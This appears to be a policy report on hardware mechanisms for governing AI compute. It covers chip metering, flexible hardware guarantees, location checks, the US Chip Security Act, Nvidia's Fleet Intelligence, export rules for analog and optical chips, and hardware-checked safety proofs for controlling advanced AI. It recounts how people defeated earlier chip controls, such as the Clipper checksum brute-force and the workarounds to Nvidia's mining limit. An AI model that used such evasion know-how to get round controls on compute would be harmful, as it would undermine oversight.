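A meter records a chip's activity, such as arithmetic operations, running time, power use and data moved to and from memory. Compute thresholds currently depend on figures that developers report themselves, which regulators could check against signed totals from each chip. For example, if a developer says a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and each of its 3,000 chips reports 2.5 × 10²¹ for the period, the total is 7.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the claimed limit.

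A metered total is complete only if it covers all the chips the developer used, so metering also needs a registry of chips. Even then, the total doesn't show which operations belonged to which model. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects data while the chip processes it. Such a chip could sign more detailed summaries without revealing the model or its data.

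Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory traffic, link traffic and power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers them the cheapest but weakest way to meter a chip's use, because Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to keep records that an owner can't alter. Ansari says secure on-chip metering still needs research and has no working prototypes. The counters could still be useful where a cloud company reports on its customers, since the company controls the machines and has little reason to falsify the figures.

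Cloud companies can also learn a lot without any new chip function, since they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But if 1 job in 100 were training, and the software were right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it would flag about 59 of every 1,000 jobs, and only 9 or 10 of those would be training. Regulators would do better to apply it only to the largest jobs, where training is more common.

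### Flexible guarantees for international agreements

If two rival countries agreed to limit AI training, neither would trust the other's figures or want foreign inspectors reading its code. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant for this case. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, requires that there be no practical way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that officials be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

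The design adds a second processor to the accelerator, called a guarantee processor, and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out, and allows only work that satisfies the current rules. New rules could require signatures from both countries, so neither could change the rules alone.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, explain that such a device could be used to verify claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past. A meter can show that a country has kept to a limit so far, but a guarantee processor could also show that the country's chips will enforce the limit next month.

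It could also make location checks more private. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the device could time the landmarks' replies itself and report only that it is in an allowed area.

The guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole scheme. Nobody has published how much passing all its data through a second processor would slow a chip, and the slowdown could be large for one that exchanges terabytes a second.

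CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips with adequate protection. Ansari cites another four years for enough of these chips to reach data centres, so a programme that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature, and warns that they may arrive after chip manufacturing has spread to more countries, when it would be harder to get every manufacturer to include them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most enforcement proposals aren't yet designs that engineers could build.

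### Security, privacy and reliability

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that controls built into chips would make them less secure. American companies sell the same chips at home and to allies, so a flaw in the control could expose government and hospital systems as well as smuggled chips. The center's main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access system, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

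This is a strong argument against anything that can stop a chip, but a much weaker one against location checks, which use a key and an attestation function already on the chip and give nobody control over it. The Chip Security Act blurs the distinction, because it would also direct officials to study ways of disabling illegally acquired chips.

Privacy concerns also differ by mechanism. A location check places a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, which is less precise than the address an exporter already puts on a licence application. A meter could reveal when a company trains its models and how much computing it uses, which competitors would like to know. Foreign buyers may not care about these differences. After China complained about alleged backdoors in the H20, Transformer reported concern that a tracking requirement could drive customers to Huawei.

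Reliability matters more as the penalties grow. If 100,000 chips take a location check every day and 1% fail for innocent reasons, there are 1,000 false alarms a day. If the failures were random, acting only after three in a row would cut this to about one every ten days. But all the chips in a data centre with a badly routed connection would fail every day until it had a closer landmark or a better connection. When a failed check only prompts an inquiry, a mistake wastes some staff time, but mistakenly shutting down a 1 GW site that earns $11 billion a year would cost about $30 million a day.

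The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also expects extra components and processing to slow the chips. A guarantee processor might do so, but a few short messages a day would have little effect.

### Owners with physical access

The most serious objection to these mechanisms is that they all assume the private key stays secret and the chip runs the approved firmware, yet the owner has the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it. CNAS says that even the H100's protections for confidential data don't hold against someone with physical access. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method recognised the right GPU up to 100% of the time, but only in small tests.

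How much protection against tampering a chip needs depends on its owner. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia would lose a great deal if an inspector found a damaged seal. For such owners, CNAS thinks chips could be tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves a permanent mark, and be inspected occasionally. Ansari also argues for this standard over a perfectly tamper-proof chip, and compares it to the way the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. A buyer who has smuggled chips into a country that admits no inspectors has no reason to worry about marks. Only a chip that stops working when someone tampers with it would help against that buyer, and no AI chip on sale does that.

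## What has become of plans to build controls into chips?

Of the planned controls, only the location check has made much progress, and only as software for existing chips. In early December 2026 Congress was preparing to vote on a bill that would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had been smuggled. Nvidia had just said it would require some foreign customers to run tracking software, though its industry association had earlier said such tracking might be infeasible. Controls that could stop or slow an AI chip remain proposals. Three earlier attempts to build controls into widely sold chips all ended in retreat, which helps explain the caution.

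### Three earlier attempts

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but left the police a way to listen in. Each chip had its own secret key. The government planned to split a copy of each key in half, store the halves at two agencies, and combine them for an authorised wiretap. Officials estimated that this would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

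At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data from which the police could recover the call's encryption key. The block included a 16-bit checksum, a short number that told the receiving phone that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 different checksums. A caller could try random blocks on a Clipper chip until one passed by luck. At about 38 thousandths of a second per attempt, this would take on average:

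65,536 × 0.038 = 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

The phones would then encrypt the call as usual, but the police would find nothing useful in the block. Few people wanted the chip anyway. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 AT&T phone devices containing it, at a list price of roughly $1,200 each, but private buyers could already get encryption software without government access. The scheme was defunct by 1996.

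In January 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processor would carry a 96-bit serial number that programs could read, so that online shops and IT departments could recognise a particular computer. The number cost almost nothing to add, but it damaged Intel's reputation. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days, because websites could have used the number to track people across the internet. Intel offered a program that switched the number off, but a German computer magazine soon showed that other software could switch it back on. Intel left the number out of its next processor design.

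Nvidia tried to limit what its customers could compute. From February 2021, the driver for its RTX 3060 gaming card recognised the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved their speed. Nvidia wanted to keep scarce cards for gamers and sell miners a separate line of chips, which brought in about $550 million in a year. It said owners couldn't remove the limit because the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another, but within weeks it published a test driver without the limit.

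Nvidia fixed the mistake and put the limit on more cards. By August 2021 mining programs had recovered about 70% of full speed, and by May 2022 all of it. Hackers who broke into Nvidia's network in February 2022 demanded that it remove the limit. They published two of its old software-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining.

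None of these controls benefited the chip's owner. Clipper's intended customers could buy other encryption, and Intel's could buy processors from AMD, so unpopularity was enough to defeat both controls. Miners couldn't easily find other cards, so they tried to break the limit on the ones they had. They earned more with any speed they recovered, could test as many workarounds as they liked on their own machines, and needed only one programmer to succeed and share the result.

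Unlike the miners, a foreign company that wants Nvidia's AI chips has a reason to accept a check, because doing so may help it get them. A smuggler is in the same position as the miners, but with far more money at stake.

### The Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a House version a week later. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Export licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been the target of tampering.

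The same text required officials to study stronger measures within a year, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and to modify the functionality of smuggled chips, which could have meant disabling them. If Commerce judged any of the measures appropriate, it would have had to require them within two more years.

Both studies had gone by July 2025, when a new draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), circulated. That draft also doubled the first deadline to a year and listed methods that Commerce could accept. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a fuller version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists three methods:

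- **Inspections.** Someone periodically visits the approved site and audits or counts the chips.
- **Certifications.** An American company, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that every chip is accounted for. An American company must also show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
- **Timed signals.** The chip answers a trusted server, and the delay shows how far away it can be.

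Commerce can accept other methods if they show with significant confidence that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination. It can also vary the requirements by region and company. Only timed signals involve the chip itself, so a "chip security mechanism" could be a person checking serial numbers against a list. Microsoft and Amazon could probably certify their own foreign data centres, leaving most of the technical checks to foreign owners.

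| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on each chip | Any accepted way to verify that a chip hasn't been smuggled |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Officials must study ways to modify them | No order to require a kill switch |
| Physical changes to chips for location checks | Not excluded | No order to require them |
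| Stronger measures later | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). This clause doesn't ban Commerce from requiring such mechanisms, and the same list of exceptions leaves Commerce's other export powers unchanged.

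The requirement must also use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. This and the exception for physical changes limit timed signals almost entirely to software and firmware on existing designs. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres.

### Deadlines and inspections

If the president signs the act in late December 2026, Commerce will have until July 2027 to tell Congress which methods it plans to propose, until September to publish a draft rule, and until December to finish it. Stronger measures could take until the end of 2030, since Commerce would have two years to study them and another two to require them.

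Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that these deadlines are far too long, and blames industry pressure. Rehman, who claims no legal training, also objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice so that sites can't prepare.

The objection to periodic inspections is a good one, because surprise inspections take less work and are more reliable. Suppose a site should have 12,500 servers, but the owner has sold 5% of them to a smuggler. An inspector who arrives unannounced and asks to see 60 machines, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the owner knows the date in advance, it may be able to borrow the missing machines back, and then even a count of all 12,500 would find nothing wrong.

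Rehman also wants Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill allows but does not require. Using timed signals would also need such a record.

The waiver could matter more than any of this. Commerce may suspend the requirements if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers haven't dealt with competition from foreign chips. These conditions are demanding on paper, but the government changed its mind about the H20 within three months, so a determined administration might well find a way to meet them.

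### China's complaint

China objected before any American chip had to report its location. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims that Nvidia's chips could already be located and shut down remotely. The regulator asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia firmly denied, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

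In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have them, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. He rejected a comparison with phones that their owners can find or erase remotely, saying those features are optional software that the user controls. This position left Nvidia free to offer location software that customers could choose to install.

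The episode suggests that merely proposing to track chips can damage trust in a company, since the bill was less than three months old and far from passing. It's weaker evidence about the effect on sales. Beijing was already trying to move Chinese companies to Huawei's chips, and it later restricted purchases of the H200 as well, so a security complaint was useful to it whether or not it believed the complaint.

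### "Potentially infeasible"

In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* of 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It said that rushing unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The SIA, CCIA and other trade associations urged a congressional committee to have experts at NIST, the federal standards agency, evaluate the technology with the industry before Congress required anything.

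But six other companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that verification would make chip makers and their customers more confident of complying with the export rules, which would bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets.

The description "untested" was already out of date for Nvidia, the largest chip maker and an SIA member. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated a location feature in the preceding months. The feature measured the delay in messages between a chip and Nvidia's servers, using security functions already in the company's latest GPUs. Nvidia planned to offer it first for the Blackwell generation and was exploring versions for older chips.

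The association did have a reasonable objection to the text then formally before Congress, which required location verification on each chip, whoever made it. Three weeks later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that allowed inspections and certifications instead. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

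In September, CSET's study of tracking methods found that timed signals were the cheapest, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The magazine also judged them the hardest to evade. That seems right when a site's owner knows when inspectors are coming, but a surprise visit can find a switched-off chip that a signal would miss.

In November, Congressman Foster said that in private technical conversations Nvidia's representatives had responded, in effect, that of course they could do it, but had never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm this. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has a reason to stress the contrast, but Nvidia's announcement at the end of the month made his account much easier to believe.

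### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free service for data centre operators. Customers install a program on their servers that collects data from the GPUs and reports on their condition, and the service can confirm cryptographically that the GPUs are genuine. Much of its appeal is for ordinary maintenance, such as spotting failing hardware. Nvidia told Reuters that the service could also show which country a chip was in, but at first wouldn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

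As late as October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion of American chips insignificant, Infobae reports. The Megaspeed scandal followed, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned. On 30 November, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, as Megaspeed did. Nvidia also promised to keep checking that shipped chips were still at customers' sites, and announced a team to test the national security risks of its products and customers, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

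Nvidia says the software monitored more than 100,000 data centre GPUs before the new requirement. That is a large trial, but those customers volunteered. Even if all the GPUs were B200s, 100,000 of them would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, roughly a third of Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

The requirement gives Nvidia a hold over its customers that it never had with the mining limit. A neocloud that switches the software off can't hide that from Nvidia for long, and it presumably wants to buy the next generation of chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt the software if that helped get its orders approved. He also worried that the new export rules were "vilifying an entire region" and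 slowing business with honest customers.

The software works poorly against someone who never meant to buy again. A smuggler can divert servers before anyone installs it, and the requirement as announced covers neither resellers nor foreign companies that buy GPUs for their own use. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it would be investigating its own customers. The government can use the location data for audits, which should help, but how much depends on whether officials can compare the data with a full record of Nvidia's sales.

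### Into the defence bill

Supporters chose the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The tactic had already failed them in late 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

By 11 November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep them in the final bill. The administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

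On 1 December, in nearly 12 hours of closed questioning by House lawmakers, Huang conceded supporters' point that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions concerned Nvidia's sales and the government's tolerance of them, not Huang's private life. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the exchange.

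Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to the inclusion of the three measures. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Eastland reported that the measures had changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Negotiators still had to publish the final defence bill, both chambers had to pass it, and the president had to sign it.

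### Diversion, trust, sales and security

Supporters have the stronger evidence on diversion. American prosecutors have charged smuggling rings accused of trying to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China. In a letter, Senator Tom Cotton's office cites other cases, including the arrest of employees of the server maker Super Micro over alleged sales to China. The office concedes that "no tool is foolproof" but argues that the ways smugglers have hidden chips call for new methods. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, endorsed the bill on similar grounds.

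This evidence shows that the existing system of licences and buyers' promises fails fairly often, but not how many chips a location check would catch. A check that raised smugglers' costs would be an improvement even if the best-organised rings got round it.

Critics answer that the loss of trust would hurt lawful sales. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations themselves, but argues that a government mandate would suggest deepening American control over the technology. Foreign governments may well see it that way. Yet Nvidia has now made the software compulsory for many foreign customers on its own authority, and a public law that limits what officials may demand could be easier to trust than a policy the supplier can change.

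Huang's warning that export limits give Huawei a protected home market applies to a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, as in the AI Overwatch Act, rather than to tracking. Nvidia already tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there in the three months to October. Tracking mostly puts sales in other countries at risk, but it could also help sales there. Under the June text, Commerce would report any changes it recommends to make export rules more flexible for chips that carry the checks. If Commerce never loosens the rules, foreign buyers will bear the burden of the checks and get nothing in return, which is how the earlier controls lost their customers.

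The bill addresses much of its critics' concern about security because it doesn't require a kill switch. Fleet Intelligence adds some risk, because it puts a program that communicates with Nvidia inside the customer's data centre, where a flaw could help an intruder. Nvidia has made the code open source, so customers can check it, but a site that stays off the internet for security reasons couldn't use the program in the normal way and would need inspections instead.

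### Foster's licensing proposal

Foster's planned 2027 bill would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect, the kind of control that the Chip Security Act avoids. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should help Foster get a hearing, but the 42–0 vote in March was for a bill that no longer required any study of disabling chips.

Such a licence check would avoid one weakness of Nvidia's mining limit, which had to recognise a particular kind of calculation. Programmers apparently got round the limit by disguising the work. A chip that needs a licence for everything doesn't have to tell one kind of calculation from another, so an attacker would have to defeat the check itself or steal the keys that sign the licences. But the reward would be much larger. At $30,000–40,000 each, 1,000 smuggled B200s would be worth $30–40 million to an owner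 who could make them run, and close to nothing otherwise.

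## What would a new kind of chip mean for hardware governance?

A powerful analog or optical chip would weaken hardware governance mainly if older factories could make it, because it would then need neither ASML's best machines nor high-bandwidth memory. The performance measures in US export rules would also suit such a chip poorly, though officials could rewrite the definitions fairly quickly. No such chip is powerful enough yet for either problem to matter much. Proposals to make AI safe by changing the hardware have not led to a working AI chip, and the most developed idea doesn't need a new substrate.

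### What the control list covers

The US export control list puts AI chips under code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The August 2026 text of 3A090, in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, applies to "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain levels of total processing performance (TPP). A note lists neural processors and in-memory processors among its examples but doesn't specify whether they must be digital. The TPP calculation adds up all the processing units on a chip, and its instructions don't use the word "digital" either.

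Lawyers could therefore read the entry narrowly, counting only a chip's digital units, or broadly, counting its analog crossbars as well. IBM's analog chip HERMES has digital units for the steps between matrix multiplications, but they would add little to its TPP. The entry's mention of in-memory processors doesn't settle the question, because some of those are digital.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the entry for computers, 4A090, covers one only if it contains a chip that reaches the 3A090 limits. A note to the entry counts analog and hybrid machines as "computers," so an analog machine is covered if it contains an H100.

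An older entry, 4A004, covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" of any speed, so exporting one to China requires a licence. But the definitions are narrow. A neural computer must be able to adjust its own weights and connections in response to earlier data, which may describe Intel's Loihi chips but not a chip that only runs a finished model. An optical computer must have logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices. Today's optical processors turn light back into current after each multiplication, so they probably don't qualify.

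Ternary chips are digital, since they work with separate levels, but the TPP formula multiplies speed by bit length and a ternary chip has no bits. Suppose one does 350 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on five-trit numbers. Five trits carry nearly as much information as eight bits:

- Counting trits as if they were bits: 2 × 350 × 5 = 3,500
- Counting the equivalent bits: 2 × 350 × 8 = 5,600

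The rule's main limit is 4,800, and whether a ternary chip reaches it depends on how ternary digits are converted to bits, which the rule doesn't specify. Ternary weights on a binary chip cause less trouble because the rule uses the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so a ternary weight times a 16-bit input counts as 16 bits.

### Calculating TPP for an analog chip

HERMES does 4.2 million multiply-accumulates in one step. A step takes 133 billionths of a second in its fast mode and 520 in its accurate mode, which gives these results on the broad reading:

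| What counts | Multiply-accumulates per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, 8-bit inputs | 31.5 trillion | 8 | 504 |
| Accurate mode, 8-bit inputs | 8.1 trillion | 8 | about 130 |
| Accurate mode, weights equivalent to 4 bits | 8.1 trillion | 4 | about 65 |

The rule uses the first row because it takes the highest speed that the maker claims and the longer of the two numbers. IBM's designers didn't use that mode for their accuracy tests, so the official figure is about eight times what the chip's useful precision would justify.

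HERMES has a TPP of 504, far below any limit, but a chip of the same design as large as an H100 would reach about 2,850. At that TPP and a performance density of 3.5, it would fall into the lower tier of the rules and need a licence for export to China. If its maker removed the fast mode, its TPP would be about 730 and it wouldn't need a licence.

Density can't be calculated for a chip that has only older, flat transistors, because the rule divides TPP by the area of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors, the fin-shaped and newer types found in advanced factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) tells exporters to leave out any chiplet (a small chip that shares a package with others) that uses flat transistors.

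An optical processor that multiplies a 100-by-100 matrix by a vector 10 billion times a second at 8 bits would have a TPP of 1,600, the level at which the density test begins. If all its electronics used flat transistors, the chip area used to calculate density would be zero. An exporter could argue that the test doesn't apply, while an official could argue that the density is infinite.

The official performance density is too high for packages that mix advanced and older logic, because it counts only the area of the advanced logic. A chip with a TPP of 2,000, 100 square millimetres of advanced logic and 700 of older logic has an official density of 20, well over the limit of 5.92. If the whole area counted, its density would be 2.5 and it would need no licence under these limits.

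TPP also doesn't measure the main advantage of an analog chip, which is that the weights never move. An H100-sized version of IBM and Micron's flash chip would have a TPP of about 3,800, a quarter of the H100's. Eighteen of them could hold a model with 70 billion weights and, if the work spread evenly, multiply by every weight in about 0.016 milliseconds. A B200 needs 4.4 milliseconds just to read the same weights at 4 bits. The memory limit that BIS added in January 2026 wouldn't cover this advantage either, because it is based on the speed of DRAM and these weights stay in flash.

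These problems are not hard to fix. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS, its older measure of computer speed, because the formula could no longer keep up with changes in computer design (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The control list does not use operations per second for quantum computers. Its limits combine the number of qubits with their error rate, according to Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an unofficial copy of the entry. A machine with 34 qubits falls under the entry if its error rate is one in 10,000 or lower, and a machine with 2,000 qubits falls under it whatever its error rate.

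Officials could write a similar entry for analog chips that combines speed with measured accuracy. They would first need a standard accuracy test, since noise differs from chip to chip. BIS rewrote its first AI chip limits about a year after issuing them, so it would probably close a gap in the wording once someone used it to sell a chip.

### Suppliers and older factories

Rules on chips work because so few companies can make the chips. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A government that persuades these companies and their home countries to cooperate doesn't have to watch thousands of other companies.

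The United States also uses the factories as checkpoints. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), a factory must presume that a logic chip is a restricted AI chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre process or better, or has non-planar transistors. The factory can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip, or if an acceptable packaging company confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

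This rule is based on the assumption that computing power requires many advanced transistors. An analog chip multiplies with a few memory cells instead of thousands of transistors, so it could do a lot of arithmetic with fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it were made on an older process with flat transistors, it wouldn't trigger the presumption at all.

China has plenty of older capacity. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, from Chinese state media, reports that SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, counted as 8-inch wafers. At the flash prototype's speed for its size, matching an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic would take about 3,400 square millimetres:

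- 1% of SMIC's capacity is 11,200 wafers a month, or 350 million square millimetres.
- 350 million / 3,400 = about 100,000 H100 equivalents a month

If half the chips failed, that would still leave 600,000 a year, slightly more than the number of Ascend chips Huawei can make in 2026. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that SMIC could make the logic half on an ordinary process, somebody would supply the flash half, and 3-bit accuracy would be good enough for the weights. But it shows how much a successful design of this kind could loosen the limit on supply.

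Flash would not be an obstacle for China for long. China has its own large flash maker, YMTC, and the flash that IBM and Micron tested has 48 layers, below the 128 at which the US starts to define flash as advanced. Governments would have to find new choke points, perhaps in the machines that bond two wafers together.

Analog chips would weaken control over running models much more than over training them, because analog memory cells wear out and are slow to rewrite. A country that wanted to train a leading model would still need binary accelerators. China's progress with ordinary chips is a more immediate threat to the choke points than analog chips are. *Higher walls, stronger innovation*, an opinion piece in the state-run People's Daily Online, says China made 41% of its own AI chips in 2026, up from about 10% in 2021, and cites a Morgan Stanley projection of 86% by 2030.

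### Chinese work on analog and optical chips

In June 2026 a laboratory for optical computing opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its backers include Lightelligence, an optical chip company (Stan, 2026, *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*). Both that article and *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) present the laboratory as a response to American restrictions. But its director, Zou Weiwen, cited bandwidth, speed of response and energy efficiency, which are the usual arguments for optical computing in any country.

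Chinese research on these substrates also began before the controls. A Tsinghua University group reported a neural network running on resistive memory in *Nature* in January 2020, and Lightelligence was founded in 2017. Tsinghua researchers have since published papers on optical AI chips, and a Peking University group published an analog circuit for solving matrix equations in 2025. The controls may have helped such projects get funding, but the director's stated reasons don't show that.

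Huawei has made the clearest statement that American pressure changed a chip design, and its design is digital. According to People's Daily Online, Xu Zhijun, one of the company's chairmen, credited the pressure for Huawei's new approach, which aims to shorten signal delays instead of relying on ever smaller transistors. A company that needs chips now has good reason to prefer this approach because it can keep its existing software and exact arithmetic.

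### How long a rule for new silicon takes

Some of the controls in earlier sections need new circuits, as a robust form of offline licensing would. Suppose Congress required one at the start of 2027 and chip makers took three years to design it in, which is within the range CNAS estimated. Suppose also that the world's installed AI computing power doubles every year and nobody retires a chip. If today's total is 1, it reaches 8 by the start of 2030, and none of those chips has the new circuit. From then on every new chip has it:

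- Start of 2031: 8 of 16 units are old, or 50%.
- Start of 2032: 8 of 32 units are old, or 25%.

In general, if computing power grows by a factor g each year, the old chips' share after t years of compliant sales is 1/gᵗ.

| Yearly growth | Old chips at the start of 2030 (today = 1) | Share two years later | Share four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 | 44% | 20% |
| 2-fold | 8 | 25% | 6% |
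| 3-fold | 27 | 11% | 1% |

Faster growth makes the old chips a smaller share of the total but also leaves more of them. Their share matters if the aim is to cover most AI use, but their number matters more if the aim is to stop one determined group from training a dangerous model. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China. At a third of their rated speed, they could do 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, enough to train a very large model. These chips belong to many owners and couldn't easily work together, but a rule for new chips wouldn't apply to any of them.

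Chips wear out, and most operators replace them within several years because newer ones are cheaper to run. Owners would replace them more slowly if new chips came with a control they disliked, since unrestricted chips would become more valuable.

Delaying a hardware rule also lets more old chips accumulate. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed a deadline for chip designers' applications by about eight months, partly to give officials time to process them. That delay involved only paperwork, but if a rule for new silicon slipped by eight months while computing power doubled yearly, the stock of old chips would be 59% larger when the first compliant ones arrived than without the delay.

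### Proofs checked in hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose much stronger control in *Provably Safe Systems*. An AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that its program or action meets a safety requirement written by people, and simple, reliable hardware would check the proof before anything ran. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better.

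The idea relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Checking an answer doesn't require understanding or trusting the system that found it. A very capable AI could therefore find the proofs, and AI systems have become much better at this since 2023.

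Chip makers already routinely prove that arithmetic circuits give the right answers. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, for about 8,700 lines of code. But no AI accelerator on sale requires a program to come with a proof before running it.

The main difficulty is writing the requirement. A proof that a program never opens a network connection is feasible because the requirement is a precise statement about code. The requirement that an email not harm its reader is imprecise, because nobody has a formal definition of harm or an exact model of the reader. Tegmark and Omohundro maintain that people can model physical and social systems precisely enough. That looks very optimistic for social systems, and a proof based on a wrong model guarantees nothing about the world.

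The proposal is more convincing for narrow rules about the chip itself, such as a rule against running without a valid permit. Designers could try to prove from the circuit's layout that the chip follows such a rule. The proof would still assume that the chip matches the layout, as the seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked correctly. An owner who alters the circuit breaks that assumption, so proofs would remove design mistakes, but the chip would still need protection against tampering.

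A proof checker can be built from ordinary binary logic, so it avoids the problems of a new substrate. Designing the new chips and replacing old ones would still take time, and customers would have to accept a chip that sometimes won't run their work.

### A chip that hesitates

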